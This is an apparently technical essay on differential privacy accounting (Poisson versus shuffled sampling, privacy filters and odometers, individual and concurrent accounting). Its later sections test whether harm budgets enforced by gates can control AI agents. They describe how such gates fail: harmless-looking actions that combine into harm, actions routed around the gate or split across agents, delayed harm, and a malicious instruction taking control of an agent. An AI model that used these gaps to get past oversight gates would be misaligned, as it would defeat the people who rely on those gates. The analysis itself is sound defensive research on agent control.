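Developers usually still report a single (ε, δ) pair at the end, which discards information again. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych et al., 2025) considers an attacker who guesses whether a person's record was in the training data, and who wrongly says yes for 10% of the people whose records were not. For one image classifier, the full curve shows that the attacker can detect at most 61% of the people who were in the data. The pair at δ = 10⁻⁵ gives a limit of 99.95%, which guarantees almost no protection. For the 1,000 Gaussian releases, the corresponding limits are about 17% from the full distribution and 39% from the pair with ε = 1.37.

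(ε, δ) pairs with different values of δ are also hard to compare. Gomez and colleagues show that a realistic mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Comparing budgets by ε alone can therefore rank two systems in the wrong order.

### When the account does not match the code

All of these accountants calculate privacy loss from a mathematical description of the mechanism. The usual description of DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, in which each batch includes each record with a fixed probability, independently of the other records and batches. Most training code instead shuffles the records and cuts them into batches of equal size. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that they shuffled for efficiency but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis".

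Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, compared the ε calculated for Poisson sampling with the ε of code that shuffles the data, using one pass of 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁶. At σ = 0.5, assuming Poisson sampling, a numerical accountant gives an ε below 1.96 and Rényi accounting gives one below 3.43. With shuffling, the true ε is above 10.99. Ignoring δ, an ε of 1.96 limits the ratio between an output's probabilities with and without a person's data to about 7, while the shuffled code can only guarantee a limit of more than 59,000. With more noise, at σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

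Shuffling does less to hide a record because every batch has a fixed size and every record appears exactly once. In the worst case the paper constructs, the outputs of the other batches help reveal which batch contains the person's record. That batch's noise is then almost the only protection left. At σ = 0.5, processing the records in a fixed order gives an ε of about 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no privacy.

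The paper uses data and queries chosen to make the loss large, and an ordinary training run may reveal much less. But differential privacy requires a bound that holds for every data set, so a developer who shuffles and reports the Poisson figure of 1.96 is making a false claim. The Poisson figure does not always understate the privacy loss from shuffling, because for a large enough ε, shuffling has a smaller δ than Poisson sampling.

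The ledger would show 1.96 however the code formed its batches, so nobody could detect the error by checking the arithmetic. The same would be true of an AI agent's risk budget if its charges were based on an inaccurate description of the agent's actions.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large-scale implementations still use shuffling because it is more efficient. Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size, which training software and hardware handle poorly, and it requires random access to the data, which is slow for a very large data set.

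One fix is to make the code sample batches the way the privacy accounting assumes. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua and colleagues prepare Poisson batches in parallel across many machines. They pad small batches with zero-weight dummy examples, truncate the rare batch that exceeds a maximum size, and adjust the privacy analysis for the truncation. At the same noise level, their models perform about as well as those trained with shuffling.

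Another repair is random allocation, which assigns each record to one randomly chosen batch, independently of the other records. Each record is still used exactly once per pass, but the contents of the other batches no longer reveal where it is. Feldman and Shenfeld report that, with Gaussian noise, random allocation gives slightly better guarantees than Poisson sampling in nearly all settings. It requires its own privacy accountant, because the record could be in any batch and the calculation must add likelihood ratios instead of their logarithms. In one training setup, their more accurate calculation lowered the reported ε from 0.985 to 0.92 with the same noise.

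Sampling is only one possible mismatch. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), an audit of differential privacy libraries, found violations caused by the software rather than the privacy proofs, including wrongly calculated sensitivities and wrongly scaled noise. It recommends that every accountant record which definition of neighbouring data sets it uses, as Google's library already requires. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (2026) formally verifies the conversions from Rényi bounds to ε and δ with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. This can rule out an error in the theorem, but the training code still has to draw its batches and noise as the theorem assumes.

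## Privacy filters and odometers

Basic and advanced composition let an analyst choose each mechanism after seeing the earlier outputs. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* that these theorems also require the analyst to fix the number of operations and the ε of each before the first one runs, a condition most people had overlooked.

Many analyses cannot meet this condition. Suppose an analyst asks the hospital for noisy counts of one illness after another, each at ε = 0.1, until a count comes out above 500. The number of counts depends on the noisy answers, so nobody can know the total ε in advance, and the search might go on indefinitely. The ε of each count can also depend on earlier answers, for example when a surprising count leads the analyst to request a more accurate one at a higher ε. Any agent that chooses its next action, and how much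 risk to take, as it goes has the same problem.

Rogers and colleagues define two tools for this situation. A privacy filter starts with a total ε and a total δ. Before each operation, it takes the ε and δ values of that operation and all earlier ones, and returns either "continue" or "halt". The filter is valid if, however the agent chooses the operations and their parameters, the probability that the absolute privacy loss exceeds the total ε while the filter returns "continue" is at most the total δ.

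A privacy odometer computes a running upper bound on the privacy loss from the ε and δ values so far, without a preset total ε. It starts with an overall δ and is valid if, for every strategy the agent might use, the probability that the loss ever exceeds the current bound is at most that initial δ. The bound must hold at all times simultaneously because the agent may stop at any time.

### Testing the charge before the operation

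The simplest filter adds the ε values. For mechanisms whose own δ is zero, it works as follows:

1. Set the amount spent to zero.
2. The agent proposes an operation and its ε.
3. If the amount spent plus this ε exceeds the total, refuse the operation and end the session.
4. Otherwise, add this ε to the amount spent, run the operation, return its output and go back to step 2.

With a total ε of 1, an agent that requests operations at 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 gets three of them.

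| Request | Charge | Amount spent if it runs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Run |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Run |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Run |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | Refuse |

The filter has to check the budget before it runs each operation. If it checked only afterwards, the fourth output would already be public by the time the check showed a total of 1.2.

The refusal reveals nothing new, because it depends only on the charges, which the agent already knows. The hospital's auditor lacked that assurance, because a refusal based on the data can reveal the secret. In Rogers and colleagues' version, the first refusal ends the session. Letting the agent make a smaller request at 0.1 would also be safe, because the approved charges still could not exceed 1.

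Rogers and colleagues prove that this filter is valid and that the running sum of the ε values is a valid odometer. The proof is almost the same as for basic composition, except that the ε values can differ from one record of outputs to another. The filter keeps their sum within the total ε on every possible record. If the mechanisms have positive δ values, the filter adds those separately and halts before their sum exceeds the total δ. The guarantee for the whole procedure is ε = 1, even though this session used only 0.9, because a session with different outputs might have used more.

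A filter protects the data only if every operation goes through it. *DDUO* (Abuah, Silence and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python library with built-in filters and odometers that tracks privacy loss while a program runs. The paper assumes an "honest but fallible" programmer, because a malicious one could use features of Python to read the data without going through the library.

### Filters that match advanced composition

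Adding the ε values is wasteful when there are many small operations. Rogers and colleagues also proved that a filter can have a total that grows like the one in advanced composition, with the square root of the sum of the squared ε values, but their version had large constants. Whitehouse and colleagues removed this disadvantage. Let S be the sum of the squared ε values, including the proposed operation. If each mechanism's own δ is zero, their filter continues as long as

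√(2S ln(1/δ)) + S/2 ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is Steinke's version of advanced composition, so the agent can choose its ε values along the way without using more of the privacy budget than if they were fixed in advance. With a total ε of 1, a δ of one in a million and operations at ε = 0.01, adding the ε values allows 100 operations. The 2016 filter allows 147, and the newer one allows 349, the same number as Steinke's formula allows for operations fixed in advance.

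The proof uses ρ, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy. Let L be the privacy loss so far and R the sum of the ρ values so far, each of which may depend on earlier outputs. For any order α above 1, consider the quantity

e^((α − 1)L − α(α − 1)R).

Whatever has happened so far, the next operation does not increase this quantity on average, because the operation's ρ bounds its Rényi divergence. The quantity starts at 1, so its average is still at most 1 when the session ends, even if the agent chose when to stop. The filter keeps R at or below a fixed total ρ in every session, so the average of e^((α − 1)L) is at most e^(α(α − 1)ρ), the same bound as for a sequence with that total fixed in advance. Whitehouse and colleagues then use the fact that an ε-differentially private mechanism has a ρ of at most ε²/2, and convert the total back to ε and δ.

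In 2021, Vitaly Feldman and Tijana Zrnic built a filter from Rényi bounds. It adds up the bounds at a chosen order and stops before the sum exceeds a fixed total. Mechanisms that occasionally expose a record have no finite Rényi bound, so this filter cannot cover them directly. Whitehouse and colleagues later allowed for these exposures by adding up their probabilities separately.

The newer filter can be stricter than simple addition. In the run with a total of 1, it would refuse even the first request, because it calculates a total of about 1.6 for a single operation at ε = 0.3 and a δ of one in a million. When the mechanisms' own δ is zero, a curator can run both filters and continue as long as either allows it. By the union bound, the chance of failure is then at most that of the newer filter alone, because the additive filter's chance is zero.

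### Why an odometer costs more

Applying the advanced composition formula to the ε values used so far does not give a valid odometer. The resulting bound fails with probability at most δ at any moment fixed in advance, but an agent that can stop whenever it likes can wait for a moment when the bound fails.

Rogers and colleagues turn this idea into a proof. Their agent repeats randomised response with a very small ε, up to n times, where n is the number of people in the data set, and stops as soon as the running loss is unusually far above its mean. The number of operations grows by a constant factor about log n times as it rises from a handful to n, and each time the loss has a nearly independent chance to be unusually high. To keep the overall chance of failure at δ, the odometer must limit the failure probability to about δ/log n each time.

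As a result, the deviation term of an odometer must be at least of the order of

√(S · ln(log n / δ)),

whereas a filter needs only √(S · ln(1/δ)). Rogers and colleagues also give an odometer that achieves this rate, so it is never worse than the advanced composition formula by more than a factor of about √(log log n), apart from constants. For a million people and a δ of 5%, the factor is about 1.4. At a δ of one in a billion it is about 1.06, and privacy guarantees normally use a δ far below one divided by the number of people.

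A filter avoids the extra factor because the curator sets the total in advance, so the filter only has to keep the loss below that one level. An odometer has to give a tight bound at whatever level the agent stops.

In practice, constants can matter more than this factor. After 349 operations at ε = 0.01, the 2016 odometer reads about 2.0 for a dataset of a million people at a δ of one in a million, while a filter can certify a total ε of 1 for the same operations. Whitehouse and colleagues give tighter odometers. Some match advanced composition at one moment chosen in advance, and others stay within a doubly logarithmic factor of it at every moment. A curator who knows roughly how much the agent will spend can therefore get a tight reading near that point, with looser readings elsewhere.

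### Filters for exact totals

Numerical accountants compute the total loss from the whole distribution of each mechanism's loss. Regehr and colleagues show that what they call the natural filter for these accountants can fail. This filter computes the exact total for the mechanisms used so far, as if the analyst had fixed them in advance, and allows the next one if this total fits the budget.

Suppose the budget is ε = ln 3 (about 1.1) and δ = 0.15. This δ is far too large for real use, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. An agent wants to learn one person's yes-or-no answer. It first uses randomised response with fair coins, which gives the true answer 75% of the time. For its second operation, it can use either a noisier survey, which gives the true answer 60% of the time, or a mechanism that publishes the true answer with probability 15% and otherwise publishes nothing.

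Randomised response followed by either the weaker survey or the gamble exactly meets the budget, so the natural filter would allow either one, whatever the first answer was. Suppose the agent uses the weaker survey after a "yes" and the gamble after a "no". The probability that the agent either hears "yes" twice, or hears "no" and then sees the gamble publish "yes", is 0.4875 if the true answer is "yes" and 0.10 if it is "no". With ε = ln 3, the definition of differential privacy then requires a δ of at least 0.4875 − 3 × 0.10 = 0.1875, which is over the budget.

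The filter fails because neither second operation is worse in every case. The weaker survey does more damage when the first answer points to the truth, and the gamble does more when the first answer points the other way. An agent that has seen the first answer can always pick the more damaging operation, but the filter checks only one sequence of mechanisms at a time.

Regehr and colleagues prove that this is the general cause. One mechanism is at least as revealing as another if someone could add randomness to its output to reproduce the other's. Apart from some unusual mechanisms that the theorem excludes, the natural filter works for every budget only if, for any two combinations of the allowed mechanisms, one is at least as revealing as the other. Regehr and colleagues call a filter free when the whole interaction stays within the budget that the filter tests against.

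| Mechanisms the agent may use | Budget | Is the natural filter free? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mechanisms | Any | Yes |
| Mechanisms that expose everything with probability δ and otherwise reveal nothing | Any | Yes |
| ε-differentially private, at most two operations | Any | Yes |
| ε-differentially private, three or more operations | Any | Not always |
| (ε, δ)-differentially private | An (ε, δ) pair | Not always |
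| Any mechanisms | A Gaussian mechanism's loss distribution | Not always |

Three operations differ from two because, after seeing the first output, an agent with two operations left can choose between one larger survey and two smaller ones. A survey with 60% true answers reveals more than one with 56%, but it can't be ranked against two runs of the 56% survey. The single answer lets an observer guess correctly 60% of the time, compared with 56% for the pair. If the pair's answers agree, however, they multiply the observer's odds by about 1.62, while the single answer multiplies them by only 1.5.

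These failures don't affect filters that add ε values, ρ values or Rényi bounds of one order. Each of these filters records one number per operation, and any two numbers can be compared. The filters measure the loss less precisely, but every sequence they allow stays within the budget.

Regehr and colleagues also bound how much the privacy guarantee weakens when the natural filter fails. For an (ε, δ) budget and mechanisms that are equally revealing in both directions, the interaction still satisfies differential privacy, with parameters larger by at most a factor that grows with the logarithms of the number of operations and 1/δ. Nobody yet knows whether the true increase is this large.

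A residue filter is a safer way to use exact totals. It stores the remaining budget instead of the total spent. After each operation, it sets a new remaining budget that, when combined with that operation, does not exceed the old one. For a budget in the form of a Gaussian mechanism's loss distribution, this filter allows on average about 1.57 times as many small ε-differentially private operations as the earlier Gaussian filter. When the operations are small and the budget is large, it allows nearly as many as if the analyst had fixed them all in advance.

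### What information the procedure uses

The filters and odometers above take account of the mechanisms that the agent selects, but not the outputs. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) compares three levels of information. At the lowest level, a procedure can use only the rules for selecting mechanisms, which the curator fixed before the session. At the next level, it can also use the record of which mechanisms those rules have selected, and at the highest level, it can also use the requests and outputs.

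Taylor and colleagues evaluate an odometer by the largest amount its reading exceeds the true loss during a session, averaged over sessions. In one of their constructions, the loss at step i is either zero or i in size, depending on the mechanism selected. The average excess stays below 2 for an odometer given the mechanisms, but grows at least as fast as the number of steps to the power 1.5 for one given only the rules.

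In another construction, the loss randomly rises, falls or stays the same at each step. An odometer that uses the outputs can track these changes, and its average excess is at most 2 for a session of any length. An odometer that uses only the mechanisms has to allow for every path the loss might have taken, so its excess grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of steps.

Filters are measured by the average number of releases they allow, excluding the fraction δ of sessions that run longest. Without this exclusion, a useless filter could score well by releasing everything with probability δ and nothing otherwise. In one example, each release also selects the next mechanism at random, with a 0.1% chance of selecting one that publishes the whole database and a harmless one selected otherwise. When δ is one in a billion, a filter that checks the next mechanism can allow at least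 631 releases on average, while a filter that must choose its stopping time without this information can allow at most 1.001.

The outputs can be just as valuable. Taylor and colleagues describe a process in which a release has about a 0.1% chance of causing any privacy loss, but a single loss can use up the whole budget of ε = 1. A filter that uses the outputs can stop after the first loss and allow at least 415 releases on average, compared with at most 1.54 for any filter that uses only the mechanisms.

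It is hard to use the outputs safely, because when a filter stops can then reveal information about the data. Even a rule that considers the loss so far and every future risk can be inadequate. If the outputs leave both unchanged from one step to the next, a deterministic rule based only on them must make the same decision each time. If it allows one release with a small chance of exposing a record, it will keep allowing such releases, and the chances will add up. Taylor and colleagues prove that no such rule can be valid for every process and still allow at least one release whenever some valid filter could allow arbitrarily many.

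One remedy is to randomise the filter's decisions. Differential privacy may permit a risky release with some small probability, but a deterministic filter can only allow or refuse it. Taylor and colleagues construct processes in which a randomised filter allows arbitrarily more releases than any deterministic filter with the same information.

All of these gaps come from processes designed to make them large, and Taylor and colleagues do not claim that ordinary data releases show similar gaps. For odometers, they see little reason to ignore the outputs if the true loss takes little computation.

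### Separate accounts for each person

Ordinary privacy accounting records the privacy loss from each operation as the loss for the person it affects most, though most people may lose much less. For example, in a count of patients with the sickle cell trait, adding or removing the record of someone without the trait does not change the true count, so the result reveals nothing about that record. Individual accounting tracks each person's loss separately and includes only what each operation could reveal about that person's own record.

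Feldman and Zrnic used their Rényi filter to limit each person's privacy loss separately. When the next computation would push a person's total loss over the limit, the curator leaves that person's record out of it. The analysis can then continue with everyone else's data, and the guarantee still holds for them.

Suppose the limit is a total ρ of 0.05 and each count has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 100. Each count adds 0.00005 to the privacy loss of every person it includes and nothing to anyone else's. An ordinary ledger adds this amount for every count, so it reaches the limit after 1,000 counts. If each patient appears in only one count in ten, individual accounts allow about 10,000 counts before anyone reaches the limit. Parallel composition gives a similar benefit when the groups are disjoint, but individual accounts also work when groups overlap, and the analyst doesn't have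 to plan the groups in advance.

This method depends on a filter theorem even if every count uses the same noise. An analyst chooses later counts after seeing earlier answers, so nobody can know in advance how many counts will include a particular patient.

The individual accounts also depend on the private data, so the curator must keep them secret. Announcing that Mr X's account was empty would show that he had appeared in many of the counts. Leaving out people who have reached their limit also biases later answers, because the first to reach it are those whose records affect the answers most.

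### Interleaved sessions

When a filter approves one operation at a time, the order of events is clear. But when mechanisms answer a series of questions, an agent can keep several sessions open and switch between them. Concurrent composition is the study of the total privacy loss in this case. Regehr and colleagues note that systems serving several parties at once need concurrent composition because they cannot make each party wait for the others to finish.

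For ε-differentially private sessions with independent randomness, the ε values still add. Once we fix the agent's strategy, the probability of any record of the interleaved questions and answers is a product with one factor for each answer. The factors from one session multiply to the probability that it would give those answers to those questions. One person's data can change this probability by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is that session's value. It can therefore change the probability of the whole record by a factor of at most e raised to the sum of the ε values.

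This argument does not extend directly to sessions with a positive δ, because δ applies to sets of outputs, not to each output separately. Lyu's theorem does cover these sessions. According to Regehr and colleagues, Salil Vadhan and Wanrong Zhang proved that whatever an agent learns from interleaved sessions is post-processing of what it could learn from ordinary composition. Their result covers (ε, δ) pairs, full loss distributions, Rényi bounds and zero-concentrated differential privacy, so the ordinary totals hold for all these definitions.

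Those results assume that the curator has fixed the privacy parameters in advance. Regehr and colleagues cite another proof that, when the agent chooses the parameters as it goes, the interleaved case reduces to the case without interleaving. A curator can therefore also use a valid filter for consecutive operations in concurrent sessions, but interleaving doesn't make a filter valid if it fails for consecutive operations.

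The ledger still has to process the charges one at a time. Suppose 0.3 of the budget remains and two sessions each request 0.2 at the same moment. If the filter tests both requests before recording either charge, it will approve both and exceed the total by 0.1. The curator can prevent this by testing each request and recording its charge in a single step, and by charging a session's full ε when it opens.

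## The conditions behind the theorems, tested against harm

A budget for the harm an AI agent does can borrow its guarantee from differential privacy only if the conditions behind the composition theorems also hold for harm. Written out, the argument by analogy has five premises:

1. Losses add up across operations.
2. The bound on each operation's loss holds for every possible history of earlier outputs.
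3. The designer enforces that bound by adding noise.
4. Every route to the data passes through a mechanism.
5. Nothing that anyone does later with an output increases the loss.

If all five premises still hold when harm replaces privacy loss and approved actions replace mechanisms, a gate that keeps the sum of its charges within a budget also keeps the total harm within that budget. Additivity holds for any measurable harm. Whether the other four premises hold depends on the agent's tools and on who else can act.

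### Harm always adds up

Let Hⱼ be the total harm after an agent's first j actions, starting from zero. Let the increment hⱼ = Hⱼ − Hⱼ₋₁ be the harm that the j-th action adds, given everything before it. Then

h₁ + h₂ + … + hₖ = Hₖ,

because all the intermediate totals cancel. The identity only requires a number for the harm at each step. H can be the money lost, the number of records deleted, or the probability that a catastrophe has already happened.

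Privacy loss also adds up for any random procedure, even one that protects nobody, because the logarithms of the likelihood ratios add. A composition theorem is useful only because ε bounds every term of that sum, so the hard part of a harm budget is bounding every increment of harm.

Suppose an agent manages a company's shared drive. Giving an outside contractor access to the drive harms nobody by itself, and neither does copying the payroll records to it. After both actions, the contractor can read everyone's salary, which we count as one unit of harm. In either order, the first action adds 0 and the second adds 1, which sums to the true total. But a gate that assesses each action on its own records a total of zero.

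*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of an expert meeting called the Columbia Convening, lists this among the special risks of agents. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal version in which an agent holds a set of capabilities and rules determine which capabilities unlock others. If A and B together unlock a forbidden capability, an agent with only one of them is safe, but an agent with both is not. Combining two safe sets can give an unsafe one only if some rule has at least two conditions.

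Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied combined permissions for decades. Of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. Such steps are therefore common, but the figure doesn't measure how often the result is harmful.

*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls a privacy harm compositional when each act looks harmless on review, but the sequence moves personal information from its original setting into one where it hurts the person. In cumulative harm, each step adds some risk that a reviewer could notice and correct. The increment identity covers both kinds, but a budget has time to work only when harm is cumulative, because the ledger then rises gradually towards its limit. When harm is compositional, even an accurate ledger can stay at zero until the last action adds the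 full amount at once.

A cap on the rate of harm per action does not cap the total either. If 1% of actions are harmful and a task takes 20 actions, up to 20% of tasks can include a harmful one. *G-CARB* (2026), a proposal for harm budgets, reports an experiment in which one method kept the share of harmful steps within its budget, but the share of task runs with a harmful event exceeded that budget.

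### A bound for every history

Basic composition requires a bound on each operation's loss that holds whatever the earlier outputs were, so bounding each output on its own is not enough.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) studies systems that pay advisers for their reports and need a score that an adviser's own report cannot influence. In one example, the score has two parts. The first is a fair coin flip, and the second matches it if the adviser reported faithfully and is its opposite if he did not. Each part alone is a fair coin flip whatever the adviser did, so an auditor who tests them separately finds no influence, even though comparing them shows whether he reported faithfully.

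The same example works for any secret bit s. A curator publishes a random bit r, then publishes r XOR s, which is 1 if r and s differ and 0 if they match. Each output alone has a privacy loss of zero, but together they reveal s. This is consistent with the composition theorem, which requires a bound on each output's loss given the earlier outputs. Once r is known, the second output is certain under one value of s and impossible under the other, so no finite ε bounds its loss.

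Suppose the curator makes the second output wrong a quarter of the time. On its own, that output is still a fair coin flip, but given r, each of its values is three times as likely under one value of s as under the other. It should therefore count as ln 3, or about 1.1, against the budget, although testing it alone would suggest zero.

Della Penna proves that separately measured influences add up when the parts of the score are independent, and uses the XOR example to show that independence is essential. Composition in differential privacy requires only fresh randomness at each stage, because each ε bound already holds for every result of the earlier stages. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) treats adaptive composition as a main reason to prefer differential privacy to ad hoc methods, which may fail when combined.

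A bound on harm that holds for every history must either be large or depend on the history. Copying the payroll records adds no harm if the contractor has no access to the drive, and one unit if he does. A gate without the access list has to count one unit every time. With the list, it can count the right amount, provided it also takes into account that the contractor's access is what makes the copying harmful.

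### Hidden links between secret and data

The usual totals can fail even for privacy if the secret is not itself a record in the data. *Differential Confounding Privacy and Inverse Composition* (Zhang, Malin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driver's accident risk. An insurer infers the risk from location, speed and braking data, and a navigation service uses the same data to publish traffic maps. The link between the risk and the data is partly random, since two drivers with the same risk can drive on different roads.

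Suppose two mechanisms with independent noise process one driver's data. An analyst works out how much each output alone reveals about the driver's risk, averaging over all the data that a driver with that risk might produce. These separate calculations do not account for the fact that both outputs came from the same data. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two mechanisms together still satisfy some (ε, δ) bound on what they reveal about the secret, here the driver's risk, but that adding the separate bounds does not generally give a valid one. Even the exact optimal composition bound from differential privacy can be too low.

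A noisy version of the XOR example shows this. The data consist of two bits, r and r XOR s, where r is random and s is the secret. Two mechanisms each report one of the bits using randomised response with fair coins, so each report is correct 75% of the time. Either report alone reveals nothing about s. But the XOR of the two reports equals s whenever both are correct or both are wrong, which happens 62.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 5 to 3 and the combined loss is about 0.51, although the separate losses add up to zero.

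When the link is random in this way, the usual optimum can understate or overstate the loss, depending on the correlation. For example, if two mechanisms publish the same noisy record, the second reveals nothing new, so adding their losses overstates the total. Zhang and colleagues' statement that the usual optimum always understates the loss is therefore too strong.

A curator can avoid the problem by bounding what each output reveals about the data instead of about the secret. In the two-bit example, changing s while keeping r fixed changes only one of the bits, so the ordinary bound of ln 3 covers the real loss of 0.51. But if a secret depends on many records, the bound must cover changes to all of them and may be too large to be useful.

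Estimates of harm can contain the same error. A gate that assigns an action a 1% chance of doing harm is averaging over unknown facts, such as whether a malicious instruction has taken control of the agent. The same fact may determine the outcome of every later action.

### Bounds that noise enforces

With the Laplace mechanism, the curator chooses ε and enforces it by adding noise, without having to predict how anyone will use the result. Most agent actions have no equivalent way to limit harm; for example, no one can add noise to a file deletion to guarantee that it does only a tenth of the harm.

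Hard limits are the nearest substitute. A payment tool that refuses transfers above $100 caps the money lost in each transfer, whatever happened before. But the agent can still lose $100 every time, so the limit doesn't keep the average loss below $100.

A gate could also refuse actions at random. If it lets through only 10% of actions, the expected harm from a given list of proposed actions falls to a tenth, but so does the expected benefit, and an action that gets through can do as much harm as before. Adding noise to a large survey loses much less of the benefit, because the noise hides one person's answer while leaving only a small error in an average over thousands of people.

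Where no control enforces a bound, developers have to estimate the harm. Della Penna argues that tests can establish a lower bound on an adviser's influence on his score, but no feasible number of tests can establish an upper bound when the possible scores are rich and varied. Upper bounds have to come from how the system is built.

Testing for harm takes many trials even in the simplest case, where each action does either one unit of harm or none. To rule out a mean harm of 0.001 units or more per action, with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, testers need about 13,800 independent trials without any harmful result. Those trials would bound only the average harm over the test conditions, but a composition theorem requires a bound for every history the agent might create.

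### Routes around the gate and later use

Even if a curator holds the only copy of a data set and can force every query through a mechanism, differential privacy limits only what the release reveals because of one person's record. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Inferential or Differential*, show how much an observer can infer from everyone else's records. Suppose a hospital database includes 1,000 women from one postcode, 990 of whom have HIV, and an observer knows that Alice is one of the 1,000. He asks for both counts, each with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. The ratio of the noisy counts has a standard deviation of about two percentage points around 99%, so he can be almost certain of Alice's diagnosis, and removing her record would make almost no difference.

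Under differential privacy, neither this inference nor the smoker's higher insurance premium counts as a loss. A harm budget could be similarly narrow and cover only the actions that pass through the gate. Much of an AI agent's harm might then fall outside the budget, because people act on its advice, other agents use the files it leaves behind, and programs it wrote may run after its session ends.

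Separate gates make this worse. If one agent gives the contractor access and another copies the payroll records, each under its own gate, both ledgers can read zero while the harm is complete. Privacy quotas do not have this weakness because, by Lyu's theorem, analysts who combine quotas of zero still learn nothing. By contrast, Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group.

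The premise about later use also fails for harm. Post-processing cannot increase privacy loss, but the harm from an approved action can grow afterwards. A password that an agent writes to a log file does no damage until somebody finds and uses it, perhaps months later.

The total can therefore rise when the agent does nothing. To keep the increment identity, the ledger must assign this later harm to the action that made it possible, so the gate has to count it against the budget when it approves the action. In effect, the gate must limit what anyone could ever do with the result. A privacy curator needs no separate limit because the proof of post-processing already establishes one.

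### How fast harm can grow

Suppose a gate has valid bounds, so that each action's harm lies between 0 and b and its mean, given any history, is at most μ. The proof of advanced composition can then be adapted to bound the total harm.

As in that proof, subtract from each action's harm its mean given the history. Each remainder lies in a range of width b, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives

Pr[sum of remainders ≥ t] ≤ exp(−2t² / (kb²)).

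Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives t = b√(k ln(1/δ)/2). The means add up to at most kμ, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

total harm ≤ kμ + b√(k ln(1/δ)/2).

Fan, Grama and Liu (2011), in *Hoeffding's inequality for supermartingales*, prove a version of the inequality that bounds the running total at every step up to k, so the bound holds even if the agent chooses when to stop within those k steps.

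The first term grows in proportion to k, and only the second, which covers random fluctuation, grows with the square root of k. Advanced composition also has a linear term, but it is small because the two-sided bound of differential privacy keeps the mean loss at or below ε²/2.

Harm has no such constraint. It is never negative here, so one action's harm does not cancel another's, and an agent can do the maximum harm every time. The mean μ then equals the maximum b, and simple addition gives the better bound. Over 10,000 operations at ε = 0.01, the mean privacy losses add up to at most 0.5, whereas the mean harms of 10,000 actions that can each do up to 0.01 units of harm can add up to 100.

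Small steps also lose their advantage when the budget limits harm. Under advanced composition, making each operation's privacy parameter ten times smaller allows about a hundred times as many operations within the same total budget. But if an agent splits each action into ten parts that each do a tenth of the harm, the mean total harm stays the same.

If a system takes 10,000 actions, each with a maximum harm of 1 and a mean harm of at most 0.001, and δ is one in a million, then the mean term is 10 and the fluctuation term is about 263. The total harm is therefore at most about 273, except with probability δ. Adding the worst cases gives 10,000.

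Most of the 273 comes from using only the range of each action's harm. When the mean is small, large harms must be rare, so the variance is small too. A quantity between 0 and b with a mean of at most μ has a variance of at most bμ, which is 0.001 in this example. Freedman's inequality uses this variance:

Pr[sum of remainders ≥ t] ≤ exp(−t² / (2(kbμ + bt/3))).

Setting the right-hand side to one in a million gives t of about 22 and lowers the bound on the total from 273 to about 32. *A gentle introduction to the differential equation method and dynamic concentration* (2020) recommends the inequality for quantities whose changes are relatively large but rare. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) applies it to the safety of control systems with random disturbances.

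The table uses the same b, μ and δ for different numbers of actions.

| Actions (k) | Mean term | Total by Azuma–Hoeffding | Total by Freedman | Sum of worst cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 26 | 9.6 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 273 | 32 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3,628 | 1,171 | 1,000,000 |

With Freedman's inequality, the mean term exceeds the fluctuation term after about 37,000 actions, and the total then grows nearly in proportion to the number of actions, k. A budget of 100 units of harm allows 100 actions if the worst cases are added, about 1,400 under Azuma–Hoeffding and about 55,800 under Freedman.

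These savings require μ to be a bound for every history. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a malicious instruction controls the agent from the start, and that a controlled agent does one unit of harm with every action. Before the session begins, each action has a mean harm of 0.01. If we use μ = 0.01 in Freedman's inequality, the chance that 100 actions do more than about 13 units of harm comes out as at most one in a million. The actual chance is 1%, because a controlled agent does 100 units.

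Using 0.01 throughout is a mistake because, after one harmful action, the mean harm of the next is 1. The estimate of the average total is still correct, since means add even when harms are correlated, but the limit on how far the total can differ from that average is wrong.

This kind of limit also suits only harms that are tolerable in small numbers. If a single harm would be an irreversible catastrophe, a limit of 32 offers no protection, so the budget has to cap the probability of the first one.

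### What a cautious gate would have to know

Supporters of harm budgets can reply that a gate needs only an upper bound on each action's mean harm given the full history, not the true mean. The gate would calculate this bound before each action, add it to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds a fixed limit U.

This works mathematically because the variances then add up to at most bU, and Fan and colleagues' version of Freedman's inequality requires a cap on the total variance, not on the number of actions. With b = 1, U = 10 and a δ of one in a million, the total harm is at most about 32 however many actions the agent takes. The procedure closely resembles a privacy filter, and the charges can depend on everything that has happened so far.

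To calculate those charges, the gate needs a record of every earlier action that could affect the harm of the next one, including actions by other agents and people. It also needs information about which actions are dangerous together. Spera's model represents this information as minimal unsafe sets. The capabilities in such a set together unlock something forbidden, but removing any one of them makes the set safe. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include one of these sets.

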